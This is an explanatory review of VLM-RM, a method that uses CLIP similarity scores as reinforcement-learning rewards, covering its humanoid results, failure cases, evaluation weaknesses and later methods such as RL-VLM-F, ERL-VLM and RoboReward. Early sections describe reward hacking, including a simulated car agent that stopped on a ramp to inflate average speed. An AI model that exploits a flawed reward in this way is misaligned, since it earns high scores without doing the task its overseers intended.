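# The limitations of Juan Rocamonde's VLM-RM and the work that followed it

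## How does VLM-RM turn a sentence into a reward?

VLM-RM, short for "vision-language model as reward model", trains a reinforcement-learning agent from a one-sentence prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in both images and text, scores pictures of the agent by how well they match the prompt, and the agent trains on those scores. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* and tried it mainly on a simulated humanoid robot.

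The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, has five authors. Juan Rocamonde, then at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, built the experimental infrastructure, ran most of the experiments and wrote large parts of the text. Ethan Perez of Anthropic proposed the project, and David Lindner of ETH Zurich led it. Victoriano Montesinos did the engineering that made larger models usable and ran the human evaluations. Elvis Nava advised on experiment design and ran some of the experiments.

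### Where rewards usually come from

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time, and a reward function assigns each step a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for picking actions) to increase the total reward over an episode, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. The reward is the agent's main source of information about the task, so errors in the reward lead to errors in what the agent learns.

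Engineers often write the reward function by hand, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for most other tasks. The standard humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, comes with a reward based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, which is a reasonable proxy for standing up. No comparably simple quantity indicates whether the robot is sitting in the lotus position.

Hand-written rewards can also look right but be wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway on which the agent controlled a car merging from a ramp. The agent was meant to shorten the average commute but was rewarded for high average speed, which sounds like the same thing. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, while those with larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the more numerous cars on the main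 road never had to slow down, but average commute time also rose because the stopped car never reached its destination.

The terms "reward misspecification" and "reward hacking" describe what went wrong there. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward used in training and what people want. More precisely, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains high reward by exploiting such a mismatch instead of doing the task. A reward can be misspecified without being hacked, for instance because training never reaches the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours.

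Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot earns reward only for the attic. The robot then earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank policies identically or one of them is constant. Hacking is therefore possible for almost any pair, but it takes experiments to find out whether a given training run leads to it.

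The main alternative to writing a reward is to learn one from human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had a person watch two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, called preference labels, and its output served as the agent's reward. A network used this way is called a reward model. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. On standard benchmark tasks, the labelling took between 30 minutes and five hours.

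Rocamonde and colleagues describe human feedback as often very expensive, which seems too strong for a single simulated movement. Christiano and colleagues estimate that five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing in the same run. The bigger problem is that the cost recurs, because each new behaviour needs new labels and people have to keep providing them while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. VLM-RM needs no preference labels. It uses the VLM "zero-shot", meaning without further training for the task.

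### From a picture to a number

The VLM in these experiments is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) developed at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. In each training step, they took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both networks so that the vectors of true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of the roughly one billion mismatched pairs did not. Other groups have since trained larger models the same way, and Rocamonde and colleagues used the largest public one for their main results.

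Turning this into a reward takes few steps:

1. Embed the prompt with CLIP's text network. This happens once, before training.
2. Let the agent act, and render a picture of each state it passes through.
3. When enough pictures have piled up (3,200 in the humanoid experiments), embed them with CLIP's image network.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each picture's vector and the prompt's vector, and store it as the reward for that state.
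5. Update the agent on the stored rewards with a standard algorithm, and go back to step 2.

Write *l* for the prompt, ψ(s) for the picture of state *s*, and CLIP_L and CLIP_I for the text and image networks. The reward is then

R(s) = CLIP_L(l) · CLIP_I(ψ(s)) / ( ‖CLIP_L(l)‖ ‖CLIP_I(ψ(s))‖ )

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The training algorithms were off-the-shelf versions of Deep Q-Network (DQN) for a task with a few discrete actions and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) for tasks with continuous controls such as joint torques. Each humanoid run lasted 10 million steps, split into episodes of 100 steps.

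The absolute size of the score matters little, because if every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If the task is to kneel, CLIP could give a kneeling robot 0.25 and a standing one 0.22 (invented numbers), and the agent would still have a reason to kneel. But CLIP must score the same robot higher when its posture is closer to the one described, even if the postures differ only slightly. CLIP's training teaches this only indirectly, since the mismatched image-caption pairs in a batch come from all over the internet and few of them are near-duplicates.

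The condition about episode length matters in CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole. In the usual version, the episode ends when the pole falls. An agent can then learn to balance from any reward that is always positive, because it collects more reward in a longer episode. Rocamonde and colleagues removed these early endings so that the agent would have to learn from CLIP's scores.

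The formula also scores one image at a time. This suits tasks with a goal state, such as reaching and holding a pose, and Rocamonde and colleagues limited their work to such tasks. It doesn't suit a task like a backflip, because no single frame shows whether a sequence of movements has happened.

### Goal-baseline regularization

A picture's embedding reflects everything in the picture, including the floor, the colours and the camera angle. Some of these details may raise or lower its similarity to the prompt even though they are irrelevant to the task. Goal-baseline regularization is an optional step meant to reduce their effect. The user writes a second, neutral prompt, called the baseline. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline's embedding to the goal's embedding should then capture what kneeling adds, and the method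 gives less weight to whatever in the picture's embedding lies off that direction.

Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the straight line through **b** and **g**. The projection proj_L(**s**) is the point on L closest to **s**. The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj_L(**s**) + (1 − α)·**s** − **g** ‖²

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine similarity. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. The values in between are easier to follow if one splits the distance from **s** to **g** in two. Let *p* be the distance from the projection to **g**, measured along the line, and *q* the distance from **s** to the line. By Pythagoras,

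R(s) = 1 − ½ ( p² + (1 − α)² q² )

so α leaves the penalty for being far from the goal along the line untouched and shrinks the penalty for being off the line.

An invented example in three dimensions shows the effect. Let **g** = (1, 0, 0) and **b** = (0.8, 0.6, 0). State A has the embedding (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), whose large third coordinate represents a distracting background. State B has the same embedding as the baseline, (0.8, 0.6, 0). Projected onto the line, A lies 8% of the way from baseline to goal and B lies at 0%, so A is slightly closer to doing the task. The values of p² and q² are 0.34 and 0.46 for A, and 0.40 and 0 for B.

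| | α = 0 (plain similarity) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| State B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With plain similarity, B scores well above A because the background lowers A's score. With full regularization, A scores higher. At half strength, the gap is smaller but B is still wrongly ahead. A overtakes B at an α of about 0.64.

This assumes that the third coordinate is background. If it encoded something about the robot's posture that the two prompts failed to capture, α = 1 would discard information that should affect the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the direction contains everything relevant, so they treat α as a setting to tune. They found most intermediate values better than either extreme. But tuning requires a separate measure of success, which someone using VLM-RM because they lack a reward function may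 not have.

### Comparing rewards without training an agent

The obvious test of a reward is to train an agent on it and look at the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a failure in this test is ambiguous: the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be fine and the training algorithm may have failed to optimise it. They proposed EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, and then measures how strongly the two rewards correlate over a chosen set of situations. With ρ for that correlation,

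D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Rocamonde and colleagues compare CLIP's reward with a ground-truth reward, the score that measures real success. In a task with a goal state it is simply 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else. The correlation then takes a simple form:

ρ = (SD of true reward / SD of CLIP reward) × (mean CLIP reward in goal states − mean CLIP reward in other states)

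where SD is the standard deviation. EPIC distance therefore falls as CLIP's scores separate goal states from the rest. If half the states are goal states and their average score is one standard deviation higher than that of the others, ρ is 0.5 and so is the distance. A gap of 1.6 standard deviations brings the distance down to about 0.32.

The humanoid had no ground truth, so one author labelled images by hand as showing the goal or not. The images came from successive stages of a single training run, the one in which the largest CLIP model gave the highest reward. This matters because EPIC distance depends on the states used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues proved that a low distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, but only if those states cover the ones the trained agent will visit.

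The correlation does not fully determine the quality of the best policy under CLIP's reward, although Rocamonde and colleagues write in their appendix that this quality "depends entirely" on it. A correlation is an average over many states, but an agent in training moves towards the states with the highest scores. If one non-goal state in ten thousand had the highest score, the correlation would barely change, yet an optimal agent that could reach that state would go there and stay.

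### The headline result

Rocamonde and colleagues gave the humanoid eight tasks, each specified by the first prompt they tried, and it learned five: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. Beforehand, they made the simulator's colours more realistic and fixed the camera in place. They used plain cosine similarity as the reward for all eight tasks, without goal-baseline regularization.

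The success rate was 100% on each of the five. The researchers trained four agents per task from different random starting points and kept the saved version with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes of it and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The success rate therefore measures how reliably the best agent performs, but not how many of the four training runs produced a good one. By the same measure, the robot succeeded at hands on hips in 64% of episodes and never succeeded at crossed arms or standing on one leg.

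## Which tasks did VLM-RM fail at, and why?

In each of the three poses that VLM-RM did not fully teach, the robot had to stand and also do something small with its arms or a leg. Rocamonde and colleagues judged the poses by these criteria:

| Pose | What the robot had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Keep both knees on the floor without losing balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | Sit with knees on the floor facing outwards, feet facing inwards | 100% |
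| Standing up | Stand without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Stand with both arms up | 100% |
| Splits | Stretch both legs out sideways on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Stand with both hands on the hips, not the chest | 64% |
| Arms crossed | Stand with arms crossed (hands that merely touch don't count) | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | Balance with only one leg touching the floor | 0% |

The robot did cross its arms and stand on one leg briefly, but it could not hold either pose.

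### Poses that look like standing

A robot with crossed arms or hands on its hips looks much like a robot that is just standing. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP cannot tell such similar poses apart. If both poses get the same score, the robot gets no extra reward for crossing its arms. The results for the other poses fit this explanation. For example, the robot learned to raise both arms, which also changes only the arms of a standing robot but changes its outline far more.

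The paper does not directly test the conjecture. The researchers could have checked CLIP's scores against hand-labelled images, as they did for kneeling, to see whether the reward was inadequate or the agent failed to learn from an adequate one.

Their explanation for the one-legged pose is different. The simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg very hard or even impossible. If so, no reward model could have taught it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which attributes every failure to known limitations of VLMs, such as weak spatial reasoning. The paper doesn't report a run with a hand-written reward, for instance one for lifting a foot while staying upright, which would help to separate the two explanations. If the robot still fell over in such a run, the physics would be the more likely cause.

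More prompt engineering and tuning brought no major improvement on the three poses. Neither did goal-baseline regularization, which gave about the same results at a strength of 0.2 as with none, and worse results at 0.4 and 0.6. The choice of baseline may partly explain this. The goal prompt was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", but the baseline was "a humanoid robot", as for every other pose, so the difference between them includes standing up as well as crossing the arms. "A humanoid robot standing up" would have isolated the arms better.

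### How reliable are the success rates?

One author rated all the episodes, with no second rater to catch mistakes or bias. This probably matters little for kneeling or the splits, where two people would rarely disagree, but hands on hips leaves more room for judgement. The ratings were also coarse, with each episode scored as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 successful steps out of 100. The main text counts an episode with 50 successful steps as a success, but the appendix requires more than 50, so the 64% success rate might depend on which cut-off was used.

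Choosing the best agent from the four training runs by its CLIP reward is fair, since a user without a ground-truth reward could do the same, but it makes the 0% success rates harder to interpret. They show that VLM-RM failed to deliver a good agent. If the CLIP reward is a poor measure of crossed arms, though, one of the other runs may have produced a better agent than the one chosen.

### Unrealistic pictures

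Rocamonde and colleagues had more success fixing a different problem, the simulator's unrealistic graphics. In MountainCar, a standard benchmark, a car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. With the original plain graphics, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but was so uneven elsewhere that no agent learned the task. The researchers then added realistic textures to the mountain and the car. With these textures and goal-baseline regularization, the reward rose as the car climbed the hill, and agents solved the task every time at most regularization strengths.

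Rendering also affected the humanoid's results. With MuJoCo's original colours and camera, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and also using a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%. The researchers did not report results for the new camera with the old colours, so the effect of the camera alone is unknown.

Rocamonde et al. explain these results by saying that the original graphics were off-distribution for CLIP, meaning unlike its training data. Few of the internet pictures in that data look like a bare physics simulation. The explanation is plausible, but the new graphics differed in more than realism. The MountainCar textures were meant to resemble the scene in the prompt, "a car at the peak of the mountain", and the humanoid's new colours may have just made its limbs easier to see. Unrealistic but high-contrast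 colours would have been a useful control.

Better evidence comes from the later *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include David Lindner, who led the work on VLM-RM. The researchers filmed household tasks in real homes to match videos from a simulated one. They tested CLIP, ViCLIP (a smaller video model) and GPT-4o (then a leading general-purpose model from OpenAI). The models did better on the real videos, especially at recognising actions. In the closest comparison, the researchers recreated nine simulated videos of someone picking an object from a cluttered table, with similar movements and camera angles. Every model made at least one mistake on the simulated versions and none on the real ones.

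The sample was only nine videos, and the team had checked that a person could solve all the real ones, so those may have been unusually clear. Still, the result is consistent with the rendering experiments. If the off-distribution explanation is right, VLM-RM would work better with a real camera than tests in simulators suggest.

### Does a larger model help?

If larger VLMs make better reward models, VLM-RM's failures should fade as VLMs improve. Rocamonde and colleagues tested this by training agents to kneel with four sizes of CLIP. Agents trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with the largest succeeded in 100% of episodes. The EPIC distance between CLIP's reward and the human labels changed much more smoothly, falling by roughly the same amount each time the model's size grew by a given factor.

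The labelled images may explain part of this mismatch, because they all came from the run in which an agent was trained to raise the largest model's scores. Late in that run, the robot was kneeling and that model's scores were high, so the two were almost bound to go together in these images. The smaller models had no such advantage. The images also left out the states that the smaller models' own agents reached, where those models' scores were presumably high although the robot wasn't kneeling. A smaller model could therefore look only slightly worse on this set and still lead its agent to the wrong pose.

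The experiment was also small, with two training runs per model and a single pose, kneeling, which the researchers had used to tune their training settings. In the introduction they write that only the largest model could teach the robot kneeling, the lotus position, raised arms and the splits, but they report the comparison only for kneeling. The smallest model was OpenAI's original CLIP, while the other three came from the OpenCLIP project and were trained on a different set of images, so size was not the only difference.

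Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind found stronger evidence that size helps. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, they trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. They also used CLIP without further training, but turned its scores into a yes-or-no reward. CLIP compared each picture with the current goal and a list of other goals, and the agent received a reward of 1 only if the current goal matched much better than the rest.

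In the simulated house, larger CLIP models, across a range of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, judged success more accurately, and agents trained with the more accurate models performed better. Baumli and colleagues measured both model accuracy and agent performance against the simulator's record of success, so the results don't depend on a human rater or on images from one model's training run. They describe steady improvement, with no jump from total failure to total success, so the jump in VLM-RM may be specific to kneeling or to how that paper counted successes.

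Prompt wording made a bigger difference in Baumli and colleagues' work than it had for VLM-RM's failed humanoid poses. In their phone tasks, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". They suggest this is because internet captions usually describe a picture rather than give an instruction. VLM-RM's prompts already described the finished pose, which may be why rewording them helped so little.

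### The order of actions

Some tasks are out of reach for VLM-RM however large or accurate CLIP becomes. Because VLM-RM scores one picture at a time, the total for an episode of T steps, without discounting, is

R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T)

Opening a drawer and closing it produce the same pictures in opposite orders, so both episodes earn the same total when the pictures' rewards are added up. Discounting later rewards breaks the tie, but only in favour of the episode that reaches the high-scoring pictures sooner. Ignoring order is harmless if the task is to leave the drawer open, because a reward for the final state is enough, but it is a problem for "open the drawer, then close it", where the last picture looks just like the first.

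A reward for such tasks has to depend on what happened earlier. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) tested this in a simple grid world, where an agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. The picture did not show which triangles the agent had already visited. Agents succeeded 14% of the time when a VLM judged whether the whole task was complete, and 31% when it estimated progress. Agents that only imitated the example data succeeded 22% of the time. The success rate rose to 100% when the VLM only had to identify what was in each picture and a separate program, called a reward machine, kept track of the completed steps.

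A further test isolated the effect of the missing memory. The VLM received the frames of a successful episode in random order and estimated how far along the task each one was. For "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", the correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. The correlation rose to 0.88 when objects turned yellow after a visit, so that each frame showed which objects had already been reached.

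The other obvious remedy is a model that takes in video, which Rocamonde and colleagues proposed as future work. *ViSTa*, an early test of this idea, is a dataset of over 4,000 videos from a simulated home, the real world and Minecraft, each showing between one and eight actions. A model scores a video against several descriptions, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. In the "permutation" problems, the descriptions contain the same actions in different orders, so recognising the objects doesn't help.

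Wybitul and colleagues gave CLIP 32 frames and averaged their embeddings, which discards the order of the frames. As expected, CLIP barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. ViCLIP, which was built for video, did no better. GPT-4o did well on short sequences, but its score began to fall beyond four actions and had roughly halved by eight. CLIP still did reasonably well on other videos with several actions, where the wrong descriptions often mentioned different objects. A model can therefore seem to follow a sequence when it only recognises the objects in it.

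Video benchmarks often don't test whether a model understands the order of events. *Video-Index* (2026) found that, across 51 benchmarks, models given the frames in random order kept a median of 96% of their accuracy on the full video. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Happens When* that models often pass such tests by knowing how typical events unfold. A high score for video understanding is therefore weak evidence that a model could reward the right sequence of actions.

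Models still did poorly on tests of temporal order in 2025. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, 2025) asked models whether short clips were running forwards or backwards, and most did little better than chance. By late 2026, the best models could reliably order two clearly visible actions, so *ViSTa*'s negative result is out of date for short, clear sequences. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) showed models four or six frames from real videos of people handling objects. When the frames showed which of two actions came first, GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly 97.7% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 96.8%.

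Longer robot tasks remain harder. In *RoboChrono* (2026), Wu, Fan and colleagues asked 18 models to put frames from recordings of real robots in order, choosing from four possible answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.3%, compared with 98.3% on matching a frame to a description or another frame. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49.6%, and the other 16 models scored between 20% and 36%, where guessing would give 25%. Five models with public weights did almost as well without images (27.5%) as with them (29.4%), so they were hardly using the video.

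Scores also depend on whether the answer choices are written descriptions or video frames. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, asked what happened before or after a given action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an old model, chose the right written description 74% of the time but the right set of frames only 30% of the time. People scored only 44% with frames, so that version is very hard. The written version is also closer to a reward model's task of comparing a video with a sentence.

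A reward model must also avoid rewarding a sequence that the video doesn't show. Feng and colleagues included inputs whose frames didn't establish the order of the actions, and told the models to answer "unclear" for these. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the best open-weight model. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, a small open-weight model, ordered the actions correctly in 81.3% of the clear cases but almost never answered "unclear" in the others. Used as a reward model, it could often give false positives, rewarding behaviour that does not fulfil the task.

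The weakness of small models matters because a reward model may have to score millions of images in a single training run. Parac and Ardon considered it too resource-intensive to query even a mid-sized open-weight model at every step of live training, so they trained a small classifier on its answers instead. Models made to score videos are not a ready substitute. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested several that rate AI-generated clips. The two that were best at telling stronger video generators' output from weaker ones' did no better than chance at detecting shuffled frames. The best model at detecting shuffled frames was right only 60.8% of the time.

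## Did later methods fix these problems?

Later methods fixed some of these problems. Most replaced CLIP's score with the judgement of a larger VLM that can describe and compare pictures in words, and others trained a reward model on videos of robots. The new methods need things VLM-RM didn't need, such as thousands of queries to a commercial model or a large collection of scored robot episodes.

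### Choosing between two pictures

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, start from the complaint that CLIP-style scores are noisy and depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on how closely the pictures resemble the VLM's training data. Their method uses a general-purpose VLM, Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V, that can take in two pictures at once. The user supplies only a goal, such as "to open the drawer". The agent and a small reward network both start out random, and training repeats a loop:

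1. Let the agent act and learn from the reward network's current scores, and store a picture of every step.
2. Draw two stored pictures at random. Ask the VLM to describe each one and say whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
3. Give the VLM its own answer back and ask which picture is better. If it is unsure or finds no difference, discard the pair.
4. Fit the reward network to the choices collected so far.
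5. Use the updated network to recompute the rewards of all stored experience, because the agent keeps learning from old steps. Then return to step 1.

This is essentially the method of Christiano and colleagues with a VLM in place of the person. Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of choice. If the network gives pictures A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), then

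P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

Rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 imply a 67% chance that the VLM chooses the first picture. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probabilities to the VLM's actual choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its probability, which here is 0.40 if the VLM chose the first picture and 1.10 if it chose the second.

Fitting the reward network to many choices reduces the effect of random mistakes. If the VLM picks the better picture 80% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Fewer mistakes would widen the gap, but the better picture already gets the higher reward. Consistent mistakes don't average out, so if the VLM picks the worse picture 80% of the time, the network learns the reverse order.

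The loop also makes a large VLM practical to use, because it needs fewer queries. On the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues queried the VLM on about 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, and on at most 20,000 pairs in total. VLM-RM had to embed an image for each of the humanoid's 10 million steps.

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The tasks were CartPole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, moving a glass of water without spilling it, and three from Meta-World, a benchmark for robot arms: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. Their CLIP baseline, which they attribute to Rocamonde and colleagues, solved only CartPole. RL-VLM-F beat this baseline on every task. It also matched or beat agents trained on preference labels made from the ground-truth reward on every task except folding the cloth.

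CLIP is a much weaker model than Gemini-Pro, so this comparison alone can't show that choosing between pictures is better than scoring them. Wang and colleagues also tested a more informative baseline, in which the same VLM scored single pictures from 0 to 1. It did worse than RL-VLM-F on all seven tasks. On the drawer task, the VLM gave scores of 0 so often that the reward network probably learned to output 0 for everything.

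The set-up made the tasks easier than they would be on a real robot. In the Meta-World images, the researchers made the robot invisible to keep the VLM's judgments focused on the object. They also started the gripper near the object and pointed the camera at it. The agents received the objects' true positions from the simulator, so they never had to interpret images. Gemini-Pro did poorly at judging the folded cloth, so the researchers switched to GPT-4V for that task, with a limit of only 500 pairs.

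The VLM's choices were least reliable when both pictures showed similar progress. Wang and colleagues measured similarity by progress, not appearance, so we can't infer from this how the VLM would handle crossed arms, where the task is complete but the picture has hardly changed.

### How weak is the CLIP baseline?

Wang and colleagues do not say which size of CLIP they used. The size matters because VLM-RM learned kneeling only with the largest one, and two later teams got better results from CLIP than Wang and colleagues did on the same tasks. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran RL-VLM-F's own code and found that CLIP did better than originally reported, while RL-VLM-F did worse at soccer.

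In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP model with 430 million parameters, much smaller than VLM-RM's largest. It succeeded in every test episode of CartPole, soccer and rope straightening, in 67% of episodes of sweeping and in 33% of episodes of opening the drawer, but never at moving the water. RL-VLM-F reached 100% on all six tasks.

These figures come from three training runs, with five test episodes for the best saved version of the agent. Choosing the best version overstates the performance of a method whose agents learn a task and then lose it, and Luu and colleagues report that CLIP agents often fluctuated in this way. Still, the conclusion that CLIP solved only CartPole seems too harsh. None of the three teams reports a test with VLM-RM's largest model or with goal-baseline regularization, so the gap between RL-VLM-F and VLM-RM at its best is unknown.

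Chen and colleagues also measured how often different VLMs correctly identified which of two images was closer to the goal, using 100 pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task. CLIP was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but was right only 7% of the time on the drawer task. That error was too consistent to be noise, so a reward network fitted to CLIP's choices would have reproduced it. The drawer task therefore needed a better VLM as well as a better way of querying it.

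### Ratings instead of comparisons

Luu and colleagues went back to having the VLM judge one example at a time. In their method, ERL-VLM, the VLM rates a picture or a short sequence of pictures, for instance as "bad", "average" or "good", and a reward network is fitted to the ratings. They argue that a comparison gives little information for the computation it takes, since the VLM has to process two examples to produce one choice. RL-VLM-F also wastes the pairs that the VLM cannot rank.

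This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that comparisons worked better than scores. The results probably differ because ERL-VLM deals with the problem that ruined the scores for the drawer. Early in training, almost everything the agent does is bad, and a network can fit the ratings well by always predicting "bad". Luu and colleagues therefore made sure every training batch contained examples of each rating, and gave rarer ratings more weight. They also replaced the usual training loss with one that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and this change helped the most.

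The ERL-VLM paper compared the methods on the three Meta-World tasks and on four types of household task in ALFRED, a simulated home, with three runs each. All methods that needed VLM feedback used Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same number of queries. ERL-VLM performed best on six of the seven. RL-VLM-F did about as well on the drawer task but learned almost nothing in ALFRED, where the query budget allowed only about 75 comparisons per instruction. With more queries, the gap might have been smaller.

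ALFRED's instructions also include sequences that VLM-RM could not handle, such as putting a cup in the sink, turning the water on and off, and picking the cup up again. The VLM received several pictures in order, along with the names of the robot's actions, and the reward network also took a sequence as input. Random exploration rarely succeeds in ALFRED, though, so the researchers gave every method three human demonstrations of each task to start from.

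On recordings of successful Meta-World episodes, the ratings agreed with the simulator's record of success or failure 90% of the time for sweeping, but only 65% for the drawer and 67% for soccer. Agents did best with two rating categories for sweeping and three for the drawer, and did worse on both tasks with four. Luu and colleagues suggest checking the ratings for consistency before training, but that requires example episodes, which a user with only a sentence describing the task doesn't have.

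Other formats may work about as well. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri (2026) had a VLM rank several images at once, and the resulting rewards trained Meta-World agents as well as pairwise choices did, but no better. *CoRe* (2026) has a VLM compare two videos, arguing that a single frame may not express a preference adequately. It also gives the VLM a picture of the goal, so a sentence is no longer enough to specify the task.

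### Rewarding progress

A reward that depends only on the current picture cannot express every task, however accurately the VLM scores each picture. Chen and colleagues show this with RingWorld, where an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop. The score cannot rise with every clockwise step, because the agent eventually returns to its starting position, which has the same score as before. Agents trained on such a reward failed the task, while agents rewarded for progress learned it.

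VLM-AR3L combines the two kinds of reward. It collects pairwise choices from a VLM, as RL-VLM-F does, and trains two networks on them. One scores the current picture, and the other compares it with the picture from 16 steps earlier, returning 1 for progress, −1 for regress and 0 if it isn't confident. The second network counts as confident only if its answers are consistent when the two pictures are swapped. The agent's reward is the average of the two networks' outputs.

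On the six tasks from RL-VLM-F's test, the new method could not improve on RL-VLM-F's 100%. The difference appeared in Minecraft, where agents had to act on first-person images:

| Task | CLIP | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Detailed hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 59% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 40% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 2% | 29% | 52% | 58% |

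VLM-AR3L did best of the three VLM methods on all four tasks, and clearly beat the hand-written reward at milking. But with only three runs, some of the gaps are uncertain. For example, RL-VLM-F's 47% at shearing has a standard error of 38 percentage points.

Rewarding progress also partly fixes VLM-RM's failure to account for the order of events, since opening a drawer and closing it no longer get the same total reward. But the comparison is with an image only 16 steps earlier, which may not show whether a drawer that is now closing was ever fully open.

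None of these three teams tested their method on the humanoid, so nobody has shown that a better VLM, or a better way of querying it, would have taught the humanoid to cross its arms.

### Training on robot episodes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains VLMs to be reward models, which takes more data and compute than using pretrained VLMs unchanged. The trained models take a video of a whole episode and the instruction as input, and output a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A score for the whole video can in principle depend on the order of events, and the videos show real robots, so the simulator's unrealistic graphics are no longer a problem.

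The main difficulty was a shortage of failures, because large public collections of robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by pairing a video with an instruction that the robot only partly fulfilled, or by cutting the video off early. They also added episodes, some of them real failures, from RoboArena, a project in which people score how well robots carry out instructions. This produced 45,072 training episodes and a separate test set of 2,831 episodes, each checked by a person.

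They tested 22 VLMs, including their own two, by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one:

| Model | All test episodes | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (RoboReward 8B before training) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
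| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

An error of 0.8 on a five-point scale is large if the reward has to separate a near miss from a success. Errors also vary widely between robots and scenes, which an average doesn't show. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

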